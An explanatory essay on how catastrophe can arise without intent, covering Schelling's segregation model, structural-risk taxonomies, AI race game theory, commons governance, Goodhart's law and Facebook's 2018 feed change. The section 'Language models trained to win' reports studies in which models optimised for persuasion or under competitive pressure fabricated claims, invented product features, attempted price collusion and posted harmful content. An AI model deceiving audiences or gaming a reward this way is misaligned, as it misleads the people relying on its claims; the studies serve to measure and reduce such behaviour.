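# Technological catastrophe without a malicious designer, and how harmful courses might be corrected

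## How can a technology cause catastrophe when nobody intends it?

Economists, sociologists and safety researchers have long studied how people pursuing ordinary aims such as profit, security or convenience can jointly bring about a result that none of them wanted. Discussions of dangerous technology usually concern deliberate misuse or malfunction instead, but since about 2019 researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how institutions should manage artificial intelligence, have applied the same reasoning to AI. The more alarming versions of the argument hold that competition, feedback, tightly linked parts and institutions that react slowly can together lead to a catastrophe that nobody intended. If they are right, catching bad actors and repairing faulty machines will not be enough to prevent one.

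*Emergent harm* is unintended harm produced by the interaction of many people or parts. For example, thousands of drivers each leave for work at the most convenient hour and together cause a traffic jam. *Drift* is movement toward danger through many small steps that each seem acceptable at the time, as when a driver who has never crashed takes the same bend a little faster every month. *Structural risk* comes from the incentives and circumstances surrounding a technology rather than from a single accident or misuse. For example, a firm that pays couriers by the parcel gives every courier a reason to speed.

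Feedback occurs when a system's state affects its own later state. In *reinforcing feedback*, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, a rumour that a bank is short of money leads customers to withdraw their savings, which leaves the bank with even less. In *balancing feedback*, a change causes a response that reduces it, as when a room cools and the thermostat switches on the heating. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) calls reinforcing feedback destabilising and balancing feedback stabilising, and points out that neither is good or bad in itself. Reinforcing feedback can move a system to a better state, and balancing feedback can keep it in a bad one.

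### Schelling's neighbourhood model

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later shared a Nobel Prize, devised a model of emergent harm that anyone can run by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked what housing pattern results when people from two groups care moderately about who lives near them. His simplest version puts 70 residents, 35 "stars" and 35 "zeros", on a line in an order taken from a column of random digits.

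1. Each resident looks at the four nearest neighbours on either side and is content if at least half of them are of his own kind. At the start, 26 of the 70 are discontented.
2. The discontented take turns, from left to right. Each moves to the nearest spot where half his neighbours would be like him and squeezes in between two others. Nobody tries to foresee what the rest will do.
3. Every move alters the neighbourhood that the mover leaves and the one he enters. Some residents who were content lose a like neighbour and now want to move. Others find that the problem has solved itself, and stay.
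4. After the first round eight residents are newly discontented. They move in their turn, and then everyone is content and the movement stops.

The line now consists of six solid blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 residents. Nobody asked for more than half of their neighbours to be of their own kind, yet 81.5 per cent are, and 30 of the 70 residents have no neighbour of the other kind. Every resident would have been satisfied even if stars and zeros had alternated along the line.

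The better-known version uses a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them empty, and a resident's neighbours are those in the eight surrounding squares. Residents again demand that half their neighbours be like them. In one run, the average share of like neighbours rose from about a half to more than four-fifths, and the share of residents with no unlike neighbours rose from about 10 to about 40 per cent. Schelling reprinted a shortened account in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces an earlier, more general checkerboard model to Sakoda's 1949 dissertation.

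Popular retellings tend to use a weaker preference. Planetizen, a planning news site, says that in the 1978 book's coin exercise, an integrated neighbourhood can become "quite segregated" when people want one-third of their neighbours to be like them. Schelling's 1971 figures support this only in part. When the two groups were equal in size, a demand for about one-third like neighbours produced slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. A demand for one-half produced a ratio of more than four to one. The one-third demand had a much larger effect when one group was half the size of the other. Members of the smaller group began with about one like neighbour for every two unlike ones, and ended with two like neighbours for every unlike one.

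Schelling explained why segregation rises so steeply as the share of neighbours of their own kind that residents demand goes from about 35 to 50 per cent. More demanding residents are more often discontented at the start. Each one who moves also gathers more of his own kind around him, and each move unsettles more of the people who had been content. This reinforcing feedback leaves the neighbourhood more segregated than anyone asked for.

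Nobody can tell from the finished board whether the two groups disliked each other, because very different motives lead to similar patterns. Schelling also tried residents who wanted three neighbours of their own kind out of eight and didn't care who filled the other places, and the board came out about as segregated as before. Pancs and Vriend (2003) found that segregation follows even when every resident strictly prefers perfect integration.

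None of this shows how any real city became segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that his own topic might rank third in importance after them. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. A bad outcome alone therefore doesn't prove whether anyone intended it.

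### Four ways of classifying such cases

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved differently. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. One of their examples is the European railway network of 1914. The trains were neither misused nor faulty, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and widen the First World War, though historians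 still dispute how much the railways mattered.

AI can change the circumstances in which people make decisions. For example, it might make nuclear submarines easier to track, and a state that feared for its deterrent could then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Circumstances also shape how people build AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

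*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree to sort large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. If no single identifiable group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility". The paper's real example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars of US stock market value within minutes. If one group is accountable, the category depends on what its members expected and intended. The technology is bigger than expected if they did not expect a major effect on society, and worse than expected if they expected a major effect but not harm. If they anticipated harm but did not intend it, the category is wilful indifference. Intended harm is classed by whether criminals or states made the weapon.

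The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines motives and incentives in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states gained far greater powers of policing and global governance, remedies that also raise objections. In a "type-1" vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with very unusual motives could cause it. "Type-2" vulnerabilities require only ordinary motives. In type 2a, powerful actors can cause devastation and have reason to do so, as two nuclear states would if whichever struck first were likely to survive. In type 2b, a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging action, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is an imaginary Earth where greenhouse gases raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, and where no one could wreck civilisation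 alone. He adds a "type 0" for bad luck, in which a technology has a hidden danger that would take even people who coordinated well by surprise.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024, revised 2025) divides structural risk into three categories. In the first, a social condition starts the process, as when a competitive race leads a company to release a model before anyone has tested it thoroughly. In the second, the AI system starts it, as when recommendation algorithms change what people read and, by Kilian's account, how they vote. The third is a harmful feedback loop: companies hurry to stay ahead, governments spend more on AI for national security, and the spending intensifies the race. Kilian admits that the categories are hard to tell apart, since each interaction sets off others and it can be unclear which came first.

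The four schemes can classify the same event differently. Take a company that knowingly releases a risky product because its rivals would otherwise overtake it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would stress the competitive pressure, and Kilian would call it an antecedent structural cause. Critch and Russell's tree classifies the release as wilful indifference, because a single creator saw the harm coming. Bostrom would call it type 2a, but only if the damage could devastate civilisation. The choice of scheme matters mainly because it suggests a remedy, such as a penalty for the company or a rule that binds all its rivals at once.

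### Where the boundaries blur

A catastrophe without a designer is one that no single actor intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls risks of this kind "systemic" and separates them from misuse, in which someone wants the harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. It also reports that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue do not fit cleanly into any single category.

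Structural pressures can contribute to both misalignment and misuse: a race may push a company to release a misaligned system, and a norm of publishing powerful models openly may put them in the hands of attackers. Incentives can also contribute to a pure accident. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. Fear of a German bomb might have led them to test anyway. If the atmosphere had then ignited, the disaster would have been unintended, but incentives would have helped cause it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore has a point when it warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

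Blame is harder to assign when nobody intended the harm. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended catastrophe between accident and misuse, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But specific organisations can be at fault even when a harm has structural causes, as Arnscheidt and colleagues show with climate change. A small number of companies extract most of the fossil fuel, they do so within an economy that rewards it, and the demand comes from the constrained choices of billions of people. The economic incentives do not clear the companies of responsibility.

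### Three separate claims

Arguments in this area often conflate three claims: that harm can arise without intent, that it can reach catastrophic scale, and that it does not correct itself. Only the claim about intent is easy to show, because one good example is enough. The flash crash is one example, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which killed seven astronauts, is another. *Challenger* is also a case of drift. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how engineers saw erosion in the booster rockets' seals for years, while each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Some engineers argued against the final launch the night before, but the people who authorised it sincerely believed it was safe.

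Whether such failures could reach the scale of a global catastrophe is much more open to dispute. Arnscheidt and colleagues set a rough threshold at the death of 10 per cent of humanity, some 800 million people today. Bostrom sets his at 15 per cent, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Neither *Challenger* nor the flash crash comes close to these thresholds. The examples that reach them are hypothetical, such as Bostrom's hotter Earth, or Critch and Russell's story of automated companies that come to trade mainly with one another and eventually exhaust the water and farmland that people need. We also can't estimate the probability of such a catastrophe from past disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose three exhaustively investigated failures, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

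The case for the claim is still serious. The Cold War superpowers, each with reason to fear the other, built up 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, so competition has already produced the means of catastrophe, though not a catastrophe itself. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that most people now depend on one connected global system, in which a disruption in one place can cascade into others. This dependence makes very large unintended harm possible, but does not show how likely it is. Bostrom considers his own hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

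Reinforcing feedback eventually stops, but it may do great damage first, and the system may settle in an intolerable state. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, but by then it may have killed a great many. In Schelling's model of segregation, if nobody is willing to live as a tiny minority, a fully segregated city is stable because nobody will move first. Removing the original cause may not help, since Schelling thought segregation that began with differences in income could outlast those differences. The dispute over self-correction is sharpest for gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, which may involve no single moment of alarm.

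People acting together may still be able to correct a system that does not correct itself. People reversed the flash crash, for example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases where governments held off a technology's destabilising effects, at least for a time. They say such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to set the limit, technical means of monitoring compliance and a credible way to punish violators, and that they may fail even then.

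## How do competitors reach an outcome that none of them wants?

Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends largely on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why some agreements are much harder to reach than others. Suppose two firms are developing the same risky product, and each must decide whether to release it quickly or carefully without knowing what the other will do. The table gives two versions of this situation. The scores cover everything a firm cares about, including any harm it would regret causing.

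| Firm A | Firm B | Prisoner's dilemma: A's score, B's score | Assurance game: A's score, B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Fast | Careful | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Careful | Fast | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Fast | Fast | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two competitors, A and B, A does better by releasing fast whatever B does. If B is careful, A scores 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A scores 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so both release fast and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had been careful.

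In the assurance game, a firm that overtakes a careful rival scores 3, less than the 4 it would get if both were careful. Each firm now does best by matching the other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* to A on average and speed is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is better when *p* exceeds one half. Two firms that both want to be careful can still race if each thinks the other will probably not be careful.

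In the assurance game, proof that its rival will be careful is therefore enough to make A careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would respond to the same proof by releasing fast to score 4 points, so someone has to change the scores. With these numbers, a penalty of more than one point for a fast release would make A careful, as would an equally large reward for a careful one.

When firms compete repeatedly, they can penalize each other for being fast. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other is fast, and then is fast in every later round. The first firm to be fast gains one point in that round but loses two in each later round, so it is worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one third. This penalty is unavailable in a race that ends for good when somebody wins, because there are no later rounds.

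Which game AI developers are playing depends partly on what they believe. A company that expects a hasty release to ruin everyone, itself included, faces something like the assurance game, while one that believes it can rush safely faces the prisoner's dilemma. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that incentives explain part of the race. Elon Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant".

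But the essay gives more weight to optimism, habituation and people's failure to feel a danger they understand in the abstract. It contrasts bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These explanations are guesses about what other people think, as the essay partly acknowledges. If they are right, some developers are treating an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of a rival's restraint could not help until they agreed on the size of the danger.

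### A race with a dangerous finish

Real developers can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which each team chooses its level of safety on a continuous scale. They made four main assumptions:

- Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
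- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The larger µ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

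Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and enmity 1, and neither knows anybody's capability, even its own. Both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.009. Half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. That is an average loss of 0.005, so the team still gains about 0.004 overall by cutting safety.

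The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting safety until a further cut would bring no net gain, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. Neither can then do better by changing its own level alone, a state that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The race ends in disaster half the time. At enmity 0.5, the advantage of winning over losing is half as large, so even the first cut from complete safety brings no net gain, and both teams stay at 1. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

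The next table uses the model's formulas with µ = 1 to show the probability of disaster for two teams and for five, depending on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

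In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout the model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close rivals. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead at enmity 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.7. That would give the runner-up a nearly 70 per cent chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader is secure only at 0.2, where the runner-up would have to give up all safety to catch it, and the chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could be secure at a safety level of 0.8.

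This result is compatible with the assurance game, in which information helps, because the two concern different facts. Knowing how close a rival is can make a team reckless, but knowing how careful the rival is being can reassure it. Inspectors checking a laboratory's safety may also learn about its progress, so the two kinds of information could be hard to separate in practice. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they recommend reducing enmity through shared projects and common aims.

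These percentages don't estimate the actual danger. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that there is one finish line, and that the teams know the odds. If safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, teams have less reason to cut it. Extra teams don't always make things worse. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, having more teams makes it more likely that a strong, careful team wins.

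### Selection without calculation

Competition can have similar effects even if nobody calculates anything. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe made a version of this argument about technology in general, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". People are free to choose how they use a technology, but economic and military rivalry limits which choices last. A state that declines a useful weapon may lose territory or influence to one that adopts it, and a firm that declines a cheaper process may lose its customers. Eventually, most of the survivors use the weapon or the process, whatever their founders preferred.

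A historian who studies one invention closely may see mainly human choices, while one who compares many countries over centuries may see mainly competitive pressure. Dafoe thought both could be right at the scale they study. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related argument that states adopt foreign technology faster when international competition is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. Both arguments imply that users had limited freedom to refuse the technology that survived, but not that it is dangerous.

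Andrew Critch applied the idea to AI in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A RAAP is a process that continues no matter who carries out its steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going even if the people at the front change places, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to rejoin the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold back one member.

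Critch tells several versions of the story of the automated companies that exhaust the resources people need, and he later retold it with Russell. In one version, companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to laxer countries and then loosen those rules. Every version ends the same way, and shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would not change the ending, because a competitor would take over the work. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each system safe.

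The agreement between the versions is weak evidence because Critch wrote all the endings. Selection also favours whatever the surroundings reward. Where customers avoid dangerous products and courts make manufacturers pay for injuries, careful firms may be the ones that survive, and Critch points out that some of these self-sustaining processes protect people. The outcome therefore depends largely on what buyers, voters and audiences reward.

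### Language models trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for destructive competition. The three tasks were selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The procedure had four steps.

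1. A model reads one item, such as a product description, and writes two competing messages about it. Its instructions tell it to remain truthful.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or users, all played by another language model, compare the messages and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of both messages.
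4. The trained model then competes with its original version on new items, and a third language model checks the messages for deception and other harms.

El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama, two small models that anyone can download. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50 per cent, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Share of messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
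|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which its description did not mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Counting these, harm rose in nine of ten comparisons, the exception being Llama's social media posts. Real people, like the simulated customers, tended to prefer Llama's sales pitches after training, choosing the new pitch over the old one in 520 of 925 cases.

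The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look worse than its detailed results do. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, for example, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent.

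The experiment may not have tested competition, since the two messages came from the same model and no rival firm ever responded to a move. A monopolist training a model to be persuasive might get the same result. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them only for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nobody was competing with the prosecutor, so the reward alone was enough to encourage fabrication. In a market, rivalry matters because it gives firms a reason to set such rewards and makes it costly to drop them.

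Wei and colleagues found that appeals to logic, like fabrications, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between the two, so training could settle on whichever was easier to find. Combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for dishonest ones gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty.

Other experiments from 2026 put models in direct competition, but used different tasks from El and Zou's and usually didn't retrain the models, so they test El and Zou's idea more than they repeat the experiment. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write listings for a simulated marketplace. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, despite instructions to be honest.

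In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between models that ran rival vending businesses for a simulated year. The models' instructions mentioned neither deception nor collusion, but 12.6 per cent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion, such as a proposal that the vendors all charge $2.50 for standard items. After receiving such an email, a model had 1.65 times the usual odds of replying in kind. This looks like reinforcing feedback, though Li and colleagues say they found an association and have not shown a cause. More capable models did not misbehave more often.

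The selection argument depends on the threat of elimination, which also seems to affect behavior directly. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose memes to post for profit. Under threat of removal if they missed a financial target, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. The increase was present from the first round rather than developing gradually.

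Some of the evidence is weaker. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, report that models bidding for contracts come to favour deception when they can revise their own strategies. One model's success rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent after a revision, and it also made more false claims. But the experiment allowed only one revision, which is too few to show a lasting trend. In single-round bidding, the models had already made false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions before any revision. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards as it acts. Wei and colleagues used 100 steps, so the results may differ because of the shorter training, or because the effect depends on the task.

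### Shared pastures and fisheries

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Herders share a pasture that is open to all. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner 1 and does 2 worth of damage to the grass, and ten herders share the damage equally. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.2, so he adds the cow. When all ten herders do the same, each gains 1 and loses 2. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone, and that the remedy was coercion that the people affected had agreed to.

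In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many real commons that had lasted for generations without private owners or a controlling state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

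After fights over the best fishing spots in the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey designed a rota. Each autumn they drew lots for starting places, and every day each boat moved on to the next spot. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot was sure to notice if someone else had taken it.

Hardin later said that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons. Ostrom did not claim that communities always succeed, and she also studied fisheries and irrigation systems that had failed. Comparing them, she found eight conditions that the long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

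1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise themselves.
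8. In large systems, local groups fit into wider layers of organisation.

Hardin's herders lack almost all of this. They can't talk, watch one another or make rules, so the disaster follows from Hardin leaving these abilities out as well as from the herders' motives. But Ostrom's cases were not a random sample, so they don't show how often communities succeed. Each was also small, involving about 50 to 15,000 people in a single country.

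### Can rivals compete on safety?

Firms might also avoid the tragedy without any agreement if careful firms win more business. Critch cites Will Hunt (2020), who studied the aviation industry and stressed that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects differ between industries. Airlines have an obvious reason to avoid crashes, since passengers hear about them. In tournaments that Sakib and colleagues ran between competing models, the more ethical models finished higher overall. That result depends on the rewards and penalties the researchers built into the game, and removing harmful posts did not deter the models that had posted them.

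Yang and colleagues worked out what a marketplace that can't check sellers' claims would need to make honesty profitable. It sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. Under their rule, the marketplace ignores complaints up to about 7.5 per cent of sales, slightly more than an honest seller would receive by mistake. Above that level, the seller's reputation falls, which reduces its future sales. For the same excess, a top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as one with the lowest rating, because customers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies.

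The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. The models became much more honest only when they received a short note, after their rating had fallen, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Telling them the rule in advance did not produce the same reasoning.

Such a system works because the people harmed are customers who notice and complain. A buyer can tell, for example, that a watch case isn't silicone. Market pressure is weak when harm falls on strangers, appears years later or happens only once, and the catastrophes discussed here may have all three features. Competition on safety is therefore more plausible for defects that customers can see than for the largest risks.

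Reducing those risks would require some form of agreement, and Ostrom's conditions give a rough idea of how hard that would be. Only a few companies and states can build the most capable AI systems, far fewer than the members of most communities she studied, so the participants should be easy to list. But people outside that group can still retrain freely available models without any leading developer's permission, as El and Zou did. Almost no one exposed to a dangerous AI system has a say in how its developer tests it, whereas a fisher at Alanya who broke the rota harmed a group that had helped to write it.

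Monitoring is even weaker, because a rival can't easily see whether a laboratory skipped a test, whereas fishers could see each other's boats. In the Uber case, investigators learned about the disabled brake after someone had died. Governments can inspect and fine companies on their own territory, and courts there can settle disputes. But no authority stands above states, so one state can punish another that cheats mainly by withdrawing its own cooperation.

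It is also uncertain whether competitors may legally coordinate. Li and colleagues note that an agreement to do so can violate antitrust law even if the companies never carry it out. A pact to delay risky releases differs from price fixing, but companies would probably want a regulator's assurance before signing one.

The fishers of Alanya also had about ten years to find rules that worked, because a bad season did not destroy the fishery. A developer who believes the first team to finish will win everything expects no later chance to punish a rival who cheats. If the first serious failure is irreversible, nobody will have a chance to improve the rules afterward.

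## What happens when a system pursues a measured target?

Companies usually can't directly measure what they want from a product, such as satisfied readers or honest advice, so they reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. El and Zou's models, for example, learned to win an audience's approval, and some became less truthful as they did so.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, a line quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a looser form: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

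Suppose a website ranks 100 posts by how many comments they attract. Ninety-nine of them range evenly in value to readers from 0 to 10, and among these, better posts always get more comments. The remaining post has a value of −10, but it starts a quarrel and gets more comments than any other. The table shows what happens as the site becomes more selective.

| Posts shown | Average value to readers |
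|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.9 |
| The 50 with most comments | 7.2 |
| The 20 with most comments | 8.1 |
| The 5 with most comments | 5.9 |
| The 1 with most comments | −10 |

Selecting posts by comments works well at first because it removes dull posts. At the limit, it selects the one post for which comments are a misleading measure. A designer who had tried only the first three settings would have expected further selection to help. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the drop from the best result to the result under full optimization pressure. Here, that drop is about 18 points.

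El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Extreme incomes, for example, are more common than extreme heights. If errors in the measure are distributed more like incomes, the highest scores are more likely to come from errors than from quality.

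Their proof assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and found the same kind of effect when extreme values of both the error and the goal were rare. When extreme errors were more common, they found a case in which pushing the measure too far did harm.

*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which a proxy can fail, following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. All four could affect the website:

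- *Regressional*: comments reflect luck as well as quality, so the top posts include some that happened to appear on a busy evening.
- *Extremal*: comments indicate quality among ordinary posts, but not among the few with thousands of comments.
- *Causal*: good posts cause comments, but begging readers to comment does not make a post good.
- *Adversarial*: publishers learn what the site rewards and supply it, just as a developer might train an AI model to pass a particular safety test.

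The table also assumes that the posts stay the same, whereas real publishers respond to the ranking. If 20 of the 100 posts started quarrels, the top 20 would have an average value of −10 instead of 8.1. The gap can then widen through reinforcing feedback:

1. The site shows people the posts that it predicts will attract comments.
2. Publishers see that quarrels reach more readers, and write more of them.
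3. Readers come across quarrelsome accounts more often, and some start following them.
4. The software learns from the new comments, which now come from a more quarrelsome site, and ranks the next posts accordingly.

### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the stream users see when they open the site. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would favour posts that start conversations, and would rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers. He expected some people to exploit the new ranking, and promised to demote posts that goad readers into commenting.

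Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* to describe how Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions." A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before those multipliers, four significant comments outweighed a hundred likes, and the reported point values were the same whether a comment was an insult or a condolence.

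The company had two motives. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. Likes, comments and reshares had also declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. Staff also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

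Publishers and politicians had adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while the site's posts on animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works".

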